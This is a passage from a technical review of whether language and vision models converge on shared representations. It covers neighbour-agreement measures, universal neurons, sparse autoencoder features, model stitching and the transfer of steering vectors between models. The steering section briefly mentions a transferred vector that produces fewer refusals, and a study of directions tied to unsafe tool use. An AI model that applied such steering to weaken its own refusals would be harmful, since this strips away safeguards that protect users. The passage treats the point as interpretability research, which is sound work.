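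Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at one hundredth of the pool's size as the pool grew. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, almost exactly that proportion, so it had measured agreement about broad groups of items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local similarity that survived calibration and the global similarity that lost its trend both reflect the same coarse overlap.

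Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of the set's size. With k fixed, an item's nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer to it, so the test is stricter. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs, the median score between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But when k was the same fraction of the set, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4 per cent of each other.

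This changes the description of the result more than its substance, since Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as the set grows. Scale alone doesn't explain the loss of agreement, because the rate of loss differs between pairs of models. Shi and colleagues found that each doubling of the set cut the score by about a third for a vision model and a language model, by about 14 per cent for two vision models, and by less than 1 per cent for two language models that differed only in their random starting weights. So image and text models lose agreement on fine distinctions that models of the same modality largely share.

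It is less clear how much fine structure image and text models share. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, whose labels allow comparisons within a single category. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Across the whole dataset, image and text models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Within single categories they reached 77 to 85 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that the modalities share coarse structure but organise the detail differently. Longer captions improved agreement only until they reached about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

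How much agreement grows with capability also depends on the share of the data each neighbourhood covers. In the pool of a million, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at k = 10 and came back at k = 10,000. In the original set of 1,024, Gröger and colleagues found the trend clearest at k = 10 and flatter among the larger models at k = 100. The best evidence for convergence between images and text therefore concerns neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent of the data, and it is weaker for smaller and larger ones.

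Alignment between language and vision models may also have stopped growing. Koepke and colleagues measured how well 55 language models, including recent ones, aligned with the vision model DINOv2. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the trend fitted to the original models, and their alignment levelled off. On tests of text prediction and everyday common sense, the old trend partly continued. The researchers did not also improve the vision models, so limits in those models could have caused some of the levelling off, although it appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

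### Spanning trees and distances

Unlike mKNN, CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that either difference could explain the contrast between the two measures' results. Separating these explanations required a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances.

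One similarity score compares the minimum spanning trees of two models. Each tree starts with a link between the two inputs that the model places closest together, then adds the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through other links. The tree is complete when every input is connected, which takes n − 1 links for n inputs. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

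For the six photographs and captions used earlier to illustrate mKNN, the vision model's tree links dog–wolf, truck–car, cat–dog, sled–truck and wolf–sled. The language model's tree links truck–car, wolf–sled, dog–sled, cat–dog and wolf–truck. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6.

You and colleagues found that tree overlap was significant after calibration for all 204 pairs of real models and generally rose with capability. They concluded that models converge on global relationships as well as local ones. But tree overlap also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN, which suggests that the two scores might measure nearly the same thing.

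Shi and colleagues explain that a spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to anything else. In the six-item example, four of the five links in each tree are nearest-neighbour links. In the real models, these links make up 84 to 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links that two trees share. Most of the supposedly global score therefore repeats what mKNN with k = 1 already measures.

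Global structure would show up in the remaining links, which join one cluster to another. At least 93 per cent of vision-language model pairs shared more of these links than chance would predict. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap grows with model size. In BLOOMZ the trend was 0.57, well within what chance could produce. So the models share some global structure beyond nearest neighbours, but there is so far no good evidence that they are converging on it.

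You et al. also tested distances more carefully. They kept the shared neighbours and tree links but reduced the credit for each one according to how much the two models' distances differed. On the mildest setting, mKNN kept 86 per cent of its value. On a setting where a 1 per cent mismatch cuts the credit by about 63 per cent, it kept 6 per cent. Some fall is inevitable under such a rule, so the trend with capability is more informative. It flattened as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and tree links. This supports the Aristotelian claim about distances better than the original test did.

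The mismatch would be harmless if the models ranked all distances in the same order but stretched them differently. Gröger and colleagues suggested something like this for neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested it by fitting curves that convert one model's distances into the other's. Allowing any order-preserving curve, rather than only a straight line, explained at most about another 0.1 per cent of the discrepancy. Vision and language models therefore differ in the order of distances as well as their sizes, so no change of scale would make them match.

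### What neighbour agreement can show about concepts

Step 1 of the inference, that separately trained models converge, needs to be stated more narrowly. Vision and language models resemble each other more than expected by chance on every standard kind of measure. Their agreement on broad neighbourhoods grows with capability, at least among the models that Huh and colleagues tested and with their preprocessing. Models of the same modality agree much more, even on which of a million items is nearest to a given one. Whether overall geometry is converging remains unsettled.

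Agreement about broad neighbourhoods is some evidence of shared categories. If a photograph of a spaniel and its caption both have mostly dogs among their neighbours, the two models group the items similarly. But the score doesn't show what the grouped items have in common. The neighbours might all be dogs, or pets, or things people photograph in parks, and a researcher has to look at the items to find out.

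A high mKNN score also doesn't guarantee that both models encode "dog" as a direction. One network could place its inputs along a straight line with the dogs at one end, so that a single threshold separates them from everything else. A second network could wind the same line into a loose spiral with the dogs at the centre. If the turns are far enough apart, every input keeps the same neighbours and mKNN is 1. But the other inputs now surround the dogs, so no straight cut separates the two groups, and a linear probe for dogs would fail in the second network despite working in the first.

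Two models can also share a concept and still get a low score. Suppose a million photographs include 5,000 of dogs, and in both models the ten nearest neighbours of every dog photograph are other dogs. If one model arranges dogs by pose and the other by breed, with no relation between the two orderings, their neighbour lists will overlap by only about 0.002, even though the models agree perfectly about which photographs show dogs. The collapse in scores that Koepke and colleagues found is therefore compatible with image and text models sharing many everyday categories. It counts against the stronger claim that they also share the finer structure inside those categories, such as which two spaniels are most alike.

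## Matching individual features and circuits across models

Two models can represent the same inputs as similar even if they have no individual features or circuits in common. To find out whether both contain a dog feature, a researcher has to choose a candidate in one model, find its closest counterpart in the other, and check whether the match is better than chance. This tests universality, the third claim in *Zoom In*.

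### Pairing neurons

The early evidence came mostly from vision models. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues studied whether different networks learn the same representations, which they called convergent learning. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same axes within them. A subspace is a flat region such as a plane, and one can draw axes on a plane in many ways. *Zoom In* described its curve detectors in 2020, and in 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of models for shared units, which they named Rosetta neurons.

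Gurnee and colleagues looked for such units in five copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The copies had the same design and training data but different random starting weights (seeds).

1. Run the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through every copy and record each neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron in the first copy, compute its correlation with every neuron in another copy, and keep the highest.
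3. Replace the second copy's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and find the highest correlation again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, and average the result over the other four copies.

In symbols, the excess correlation of neuron i is

excess(i) = average over copies m of [ maxⱼ corr(i, j) − maxⱼ corr(i, j′) ]

where j runs over the neurons of copy m and j′ over the random mixtures. Step 3 allows for lucky matches, much as null calibration does for similarity scores. It also tests whether neurons are special. If the copies shared only a subspace, an arbitrary mixture would match about as well as a neuron does.

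In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and about 4.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues concede that no principled threshold separates universal neurons from the rest. They compared copies that differed only in their random seeds, the most favourable conditions they could choose, so we would expect fewer matches between models that differ in design or data.

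The neurons that did match were unusual. Most were inactive on nearly all inputs and strongly active on a few, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single thing. Most also had clear interpretations. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, another was active in medical text, and a third lowered the probability of the model predicting a year between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had a good match in all of them, often at a similar depth.

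Universal neurons may also be disproportionately important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they become more common during training, and that setting all the non-universal neurons to zero changes the model's predictions very little. If the threshold were as strict as the one Gurnee and colleagues used, the experiment would have switched off more than 95 per cent of the neurons, which would make the result remarkable.

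### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Two networks can share many features even if few of their neurons match. Suppose that one network has a neuron that responds to cats and cars, and another has a neuron that responds to cats and bridges. If cats, cars and bridges each appear in 1 per cent of inputs, and never together, the two neurons have a correlation of only about 0.49, even though both networks detect cats. Polysemantic neurons like these led researchers to match the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead, since an SAE is meant to give each concept, such as cats, its own direction.

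In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) took sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for pairs of language models and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They then tested whether the matched features were arranged similarly, for example whether "king" lies near "queen" in both models. Their main measure was SVCCA, which discards minor directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis. The score was 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random.

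Features on a common theme often matched well too. For 24 emotion-related features in two Pythia models, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs. The exception was a set of 21 country features in two generations of Gemma, which scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. That difference could have been due to chance.

These scores cover only the features that remained after heavy filtering. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no shared keyword among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. The filtering left between 10 and 30 per cent of the pairs and, as they acknowledge, raised the scores. The results are therefore good evidence that features which respond to the same words also have similar geometric relations, but not that most of one dictionary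 has a counterpart in another. Their second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195 for the two Gemma models. That is far above the random baseline of 0.0004, but it fits the earlier finding that distances match less well across models than neighbours do.

Junxuan Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) found corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that this kind of matching requires models that split text into the same tokens, and that it pairs only a minority of features.

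### Different features from the same activations

A feature in one model may have no match in another model because the models differ, or only because their SAEs do. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, separated these possibilities by studying one model at a time. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random starting weights.

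For each feature, an SAE has an encoder direction, which it uses to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which it uses to rebuild the activations. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

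By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger SAEs for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in a second SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

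Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a full list of the features the model uses. Overlap between SAEs fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs, an older type that penalises total activation, overlapped more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent overlap.

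### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent of features reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test, which compared only decoder directions, was easier.

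Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. They removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

The stable and unstable features also responded to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find concepts with SAEs, because the unstable features mostly respond to fragments of spelling, capitals and punctuation.

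Stability could still come from a consistent bias in the SAE. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, so most of the stability in the trained model must depend on something the model learned. Automatic interpretation was a much poorer test, because descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly for predicting their activity. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature exists outside one particular SAE.

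Individual unstable features seldom reappeared in other runs, but the directions they spanned in one run accounted well for the unstable features in others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs had learned different axes for the same region of activation space, much as Li and colleagues had reported for whole networks a decade earlier.

An experiment with artificial data showed how this could happen. It used 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A feature they learned for the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run, because many sets of axes describe a plane about equally well.

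The pattern is less clear in GPT-2. Its unstable features spread over roughly 60 to 65 per cent as many dimensions as the layer has, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones, so the region they share is very large. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that ambiguity about axes may not explain every unstable feature.

More training data helps up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training set from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues used the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose to compare SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

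| Training tokens (Gemma-2-2B) | Features shared with reference, TopK type | Features shared with reference, ReLU type |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The small SAEs already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has settled on particular features. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data will lead two SAEs to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. The plane in the artificial example violates the second condition, and no amount of data would change that.

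Their percentages probably overstate how well SAEs with different seeds would agree. Two of their three example matched pairs have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features in each, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary for several models at once, instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues used a method called SharedSAE to do this for four language models of one to two billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3).

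1. Run the same text through all four models and line up the tokens, which each model splits differently.
2. Use a separate encoder for each model to turn its activation vector into amounts of 32,768 shared features.
3. Scale the four sets of amounts, add them together, and keep the 128 features with the highest totals for all four models. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the features alone.
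4. Use a separate decoder for each model to rebuild its activations from those features, and also from the amounts that the other models' encoders produced.

A shared feature has a different direction in each model. The models share the feature's number in the list of features and, if training succeeds, the inputs that activate it.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate SAEs did. Ognev and colleagues then selected features for each model independently and measured how well each feature's activations correlated between models. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separate SAEs whose features were matched afterwards.

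| Pairing | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw activation dimensions of two models, best matches | 0.14 |
| Separate SAEs for two different models, best matches | 0.45 |
| Two SAEs for one model with different seeds, best matches | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE features in two different models | 0.79 |

The third row comes from a single pair of SAEs for Qwen3, but it is a useful baseline. Matching reaches only 0.77 even when both SAEs are for the same model. The figure for two different models is much lower, so the instability of SAEs with different seeds can't account for all of the mismatch. But SharedSAE reaches 0.79 across different models, so choosing the dictionaries together removes a large part of the mismatch.

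This could mean that SharedSAE discovers common features, or that it imposes them. Training rewards the models' encoders for choosing the same features and for assigning amounts that work in one another's decoders. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the reward for reconstructing one model's activations from another's amounts. Reconstruction of each model's own activations fell only from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent of the level that separate SAEs reached, but the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. So a dictionary that makes the four models look less alike can describe them almost as well as the one the training objective selected.

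Imposition can't be the whole explanation, though. An encoder can only use information present in the activations, and when Ognev and colleagues shuffled the features among others of similar frequency, the correlation fell to about zero. They also froze a dictionary trained on three of the models and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. On average across the four choices of held-out model, the new model's reconstruction was 97.9 per cent as good as with its own SAE, and its features correlated with those of the other models as well as if it had been included in the original training. The method worked almost as well for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention from the original four models.

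Fitting a new model to a frozen dictionary still trains for agreement, because the new model's encoder learns to select the same features as the original models. This is a bit like training 32,768 probes at once, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature in its own computation.

Ognev and colleagues make a weaker claim about what the features do than about what activates them. They scored each labelled feature's role in a model's input and output, and the input and output scores correlated across models at only 0.52 and 0.48. The features' directions also agreed less than their activations did. For features that all four models used, the correlation between the models' tables of distances was 0.31, compared with zero for shuffled pairs.

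It seems most reasonable to treat the common information as a discovery and its division into 32,768 features as partly a choice. Ognev and colleagues note, for instance, that the word "United" occupies two separate features. They trained SharedSAE three times, and the runs explained nearly the same amount of the activations, but as Ghosh and colleagues showed, that doesn't establish that the runs had learned the same features.

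### A family of algorithms with different members

Even perfectly matched features might take part in different computations. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, credit Olah and colleagues with showing that the circuits behind curve detectors are analogous across vision models. To compare circuits in more detail, they used networks small enough to reverse-engineer completely.

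Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One example is the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and has to output the single operation c that is equivalent to the two combined. They report that the networks solve this by converting the operations into matrices.

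1. Look up a matrix for each input, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them. The matrices are built so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For every possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the reverse of c, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is the correct answer.

Addition on a clock face is a simple case, in which the matrices are rotations. If each hour is a turn of 30°, then 9 and 5 become 270° and 150°, which add to 420°. That is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. But a network could also make each hour a turn of 150°. Then 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 30°, which add to 300°. This is also 2 o'clock, since two turns of 150° make 300°. Both networks add correctly and use the same algorithm, but their activations for the same hour may be quite different.

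Every group has a fixed list of basic sets of matrices, and a network can use any set that distinguishes the answers, or several together. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups and found the same algorithm in all of them. In one network they studied closely, two sets of matrices explained 85 per cent of the variation in its output, and removing the rest did not reduce its accuracy.

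The networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets, from run to run. In 50 runs on the reorderings of five objects, they most often learned a set of single numbers and a set of four-by-four matrices. They learned a second four-by-four set less often, although it was about equally complex and would have performed better for the same total size of weights. So neither simplicity nor efficiency obviously explains which sets the networks learned.

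Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, and against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise every time. A researcher who had studied only one network might therefore mistake its choice for the only way to do the task. Chughtai and colleagues think a "periodic table" of features might still be possible. One already exists for groups, because mathematicians can list every basic set of matrices in advance and a researcher only needs to check which ones a network uses, but nobody has a comparable list for language.

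These networks are tiny and were trained on an artificial task with several exactly correct solutions, and larger models may have less freedom. But even a completely fixed task only narrowed the range of circuits. If the world constrains concepts in the same way, two capable models could both be right about the world and have different internal parts.

### When two circuits are the same

In a language model, a claim that two circuits are the same can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

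- Functional: the parts do the same job.
- Developmental: they form at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in similar places, such as the middle layers.
- Relational: they connect to other parts in similar ways.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott thinks the first is probably the only one that is strictly necessary, and that the others are further ways circuits can be similar or different.

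To test whether these kinds of correspondence always occur together, Trott studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens. Some heads attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one. Trott tracked these heads through the training of Pythia models at four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size.

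The timing was very regular. The heads began to form after about a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95 per cent of the variation across all the models. In larger models they formed slightly earlier and became more specialised. Their positions were much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to appear in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. A researcher who had found such a head in one model could predict roughly when one would form in another, but would have to search for its position.

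Trott identified the heads by where they attended and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions, so it remains an assumption that the heads serve the same function across models. All the models also trained on the same data, which may help explain the common timing.

Induction heads are a stronger case of universality. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again, so a second "Mrs" leads to "Dalloway" if the first one did. Trott cites evidence that induction heads in different models correspond in function, timing, relative position and their connection to heads that track the previous token. Trott suggests that they recur because they operate directly on sequences of tokens, which is what a language model has to predict, and because researchers did not define them in terms of an abstract human concept. This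 explanation also limits what they can show about concepts, since a system that learned from photographs or by acting in the world might have no use for an induction head, although it might well need to recognise a dog.

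## Moving representations from one model into another

Matched features and similar circuits show that two models contain related parts, but not whether one model could use the other's version. Researchers can test this by moving a representation from one model to the other. Suppose they find the dog direction in model A, translate it into model B's coordinates and add it to B's activations. If B starts to write about dogs, its later layers must respond to the translated direction much as they respond to its own. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, which could be equally high if B didn't use the information.

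Two models have different axes and often different numbers of neurons per layer, so these experiments need a map from one model's space to the other's. The map is the weak point because, if it is flexible enough, it can create a match that isn't in the models themselves.

### Model stitching

The oldest version of the test joins two whole networks.

1. Take the lower layers of network A and the upper layers of network B, and freeze their weights.
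2. Put a simple trainable layer between them, usually a linear map.
3. Train only that layer, then compare the combined network with B.

In symbols, the stitched network computes

stitched(x) = B_upper(M · A_lower(x) + c)

where training chooses only the matrix M and the constant c. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus B's own error.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, credit model stitching to Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who found in 2015 that some early layers were interchangeable between two image networks. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and could stitch them at every layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. The lower layers of a network trained on labelled photographs could also be replaced with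 those of a network trained on unlabelled ones, adding up to about 5 points of error.

CKA was less consistent. For one such pair it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues point out that CKA counts every direction in the activations, including any that are useless for the task, which a stitch can discard. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. The lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 photographs improved the performance of a network trained on only 10,000.

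To check that the map alone didn't account for the result, the researchers also stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

### When the map does the work

That control rules out only a map that could make any representation work. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, although its researchers had expected a layer to match only layers at a similar depth. Either networks keep far more detail about the image than people had assumed, or the map was matching something other than what researchers thought.

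Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed how the second explanation could work. They trained one network to name background colours, using images that contained no digits, and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They stitched the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers and trained the map between them to classify colours. The stitched network reached 100 per cent accuracy, although the two original networks had learned about different properties.

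The map only had to send images of each colour to wherever the digit network represented a particular digit, such as red to zero and green to one. A linear map can do this because it can send any ten linearly independent vectors to any ten others. Smith and colleagues also replaced the lower layers with random vectors grouped into clusters, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet. At the later layers, the combination scored between 97 and 100 per cent on the clusters, compared with 76 per cent for the original network on photographs. When they spread the clusters out in the digit version of the experiment, accuracy fell. A successful stitch may therefore show only that the lower layers separate the classes cleanly.

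Smith and colleagues often trained the map on a different task from B's, which goes beyond the usual procedure. But they found much the same thing with the usual procedure, using digits on coloured backgrounds where either the digit's shape or the colour gave the answer. A network that relied on colour stitched successfully into one that relied on shape.

As a remedy, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the map to reproduce B's activations on the same inputs, instead of to get B's task right. A map from colours to digits would then fit poorly, because the colour of an image doesn't determine the shape of the seven in it. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds a check on which differences between inputs each network ignores. If A treats a red six and a red seven as the same and B doesn't, the two networks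 are not equivalent, however accurate the stitched network is.

### Stitching language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the stricter kind of training on three pairs of language models. The two models in each pair came from the same family and were trained on the same data. The researchers fitted one linear map from the smaller model to the larger and another in the opposite direction, and also trained the maps to undo each other. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

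| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

With the lower layers of GPT-2 small and the upper layers of GPT-2 medium, the stitched model predicts text almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone. The Gemma-2 pair is less compatible in that direction. Its loss of 3.28 means that the stitched model typically gives the correct token less than half the probability that even the small model does.

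Chen and colleagues then applied the small model's SAE to the large model. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, ran the SAE, and mapped the result back. For the Gemma-2 pair, the transferred SAE left 42 per cent of the variation in the larger model unexplained, compared with 21 per cent for the original SAE on the smaller model. For the other two pairs, the unexplained share at least tripled. Some loss is unavoidable because the smaller model has fewer dimensions, so the transferred SAE can't cover all of the larger space.

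Initializing training with the transferred SAE saved 30 to 50 per cent of the computation in the Pythia pair. But the similarity of SAEs trained this way should not count as evidence of universality. Features that started from the transferred dictionary moved less during training than those that started from random directions, so the divisions in the second model's dictionary come partly from the first's.

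Probes moved more easily. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model usually worked on the larger one without retraining, and they did better than probes on randomly chosen features. The transferred probes did worst at classifying computer code and identifying languages.

### Steering with a borrowed vector

The steering experiments come closest to the dog example. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting a model's average activation on English text from its average on the other language. They moved the vectors between the two Gemma-2 models, reset the strength for the receiving model, and counted how often it answered in the target language. None of the 163 prompts asked for that language. These are some of the results when the 2-billion-parameter model received vectors from the 9-billion-parameter one:

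| Language | No steering | Model's own vector | Transferred vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 81% | 79% |
| French | 1% | 83% | 77% |
| Dutch | 0% | 67% | 64% |
| Greek | 0% | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 1% | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the model's own vectors worked 54 per cent of the time and the transferred ones 29 per cent. The average for the transferred vectors combines languages that transferred almost perfectly with languages that hardly transferred at all. Languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map tended to transfer better. The Latvian transfer may therefore have failed because the map was fitted on too little Latvian text, and the models could still share a Latvian direction.

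When vectors were moved from the smaller model to the larger one, the smaller model's French vector worked 69 per cent of the time, while the larger model's own French vector worked only 9 per cent of the time. A model's own vector is therefore not always a good measure of what steering can achieve.

Steering vectors for general instructions about answer format transferred less well. They sometimes worked better than no steering but never better than the receiving model's own vectors, and transfer from the small model to the large one gave weak results overall. Chen and colleagues again suspect the map, because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, after special formatting tokens that were absent from the map's training data. Some instructions also had only about ten examples.

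Chen and colleagues examined which SAE features transferred in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different subject, and called a feature structural if it stayed active across the rewrites, as a feature for the last comma in a list would. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. A list of concepts carried from one model to another would therefore need each concept checked separately.

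Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved other vectors between the same two sizes of Gemma-2. One made the larger model mention dogs, so that it continued the opening of a passage about religion with a dog-catcher and fleas. Vectors for capital letters, French and fewer refusals also worked. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the effects of transferred vectors correlated highly with those of the larger model's own vectors.

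Their second piece of evidence is much weaker. They fitted a linear map between the two models' SAE dictionaries, matching features by index number, and took the remaining error of about 114 to mean that the dictionaries were closely related. But there is no reason to expect features with the same index in separately trained SAEs to correspond. If every direction in the dictionaries has length 1, as is usual, two unrelated dictionaries of these sizes would leave an error of about 113. The case for a shared space therefore depends on the steering results. Bello and colleagues also note that a concurrent study by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

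Both studies stayed within one model family, whereas *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used the labelled SAE features of a Gemma-2 model to steer GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers fitted the map between models to each model's strongest activations over a whole passage. They compared several kinds of map and scored steering from 0 to 100, as the percentage of the possible increase in on-topic text that it achieved.

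| Receiving model | Random direction | Unrestricted linear map | Rotation or reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, several layers at once | 1.6 | 7.2 | 85.1 |

This partly answers the objection about flexible maps. The most successful map was restricted, and Puri and colleagues fitted it to ordinary text, without showing it examples of the concepts or rewarding it for successful steering. It's hard to see how such a map could have produced text about London or cats unless the models already arranged those topics in similar ways. But the test covered only ten concepts, and the models' large training sets probably overlap.

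The random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction can change what a model does. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that directions related to unsafe tool use transferred unevenly to models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that in one case a direction computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one. A random push is unlikely to produce fluent German, so the language results are fairly safe from this problem, but results that depend on a model switching between two answers are more vulnerable to it.

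### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Two models may share many directions but use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026) argue in *Convergence Without Understanding* that this happens when language models reason. They studied 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

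Usama and Chang recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it began to answer. For each model they also found the earliest layer at which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. They treated this as the decision layer and compared the models before and after it. Their main similarity scores were:

| What they compared | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
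|---|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 | not reported |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 | not reported |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
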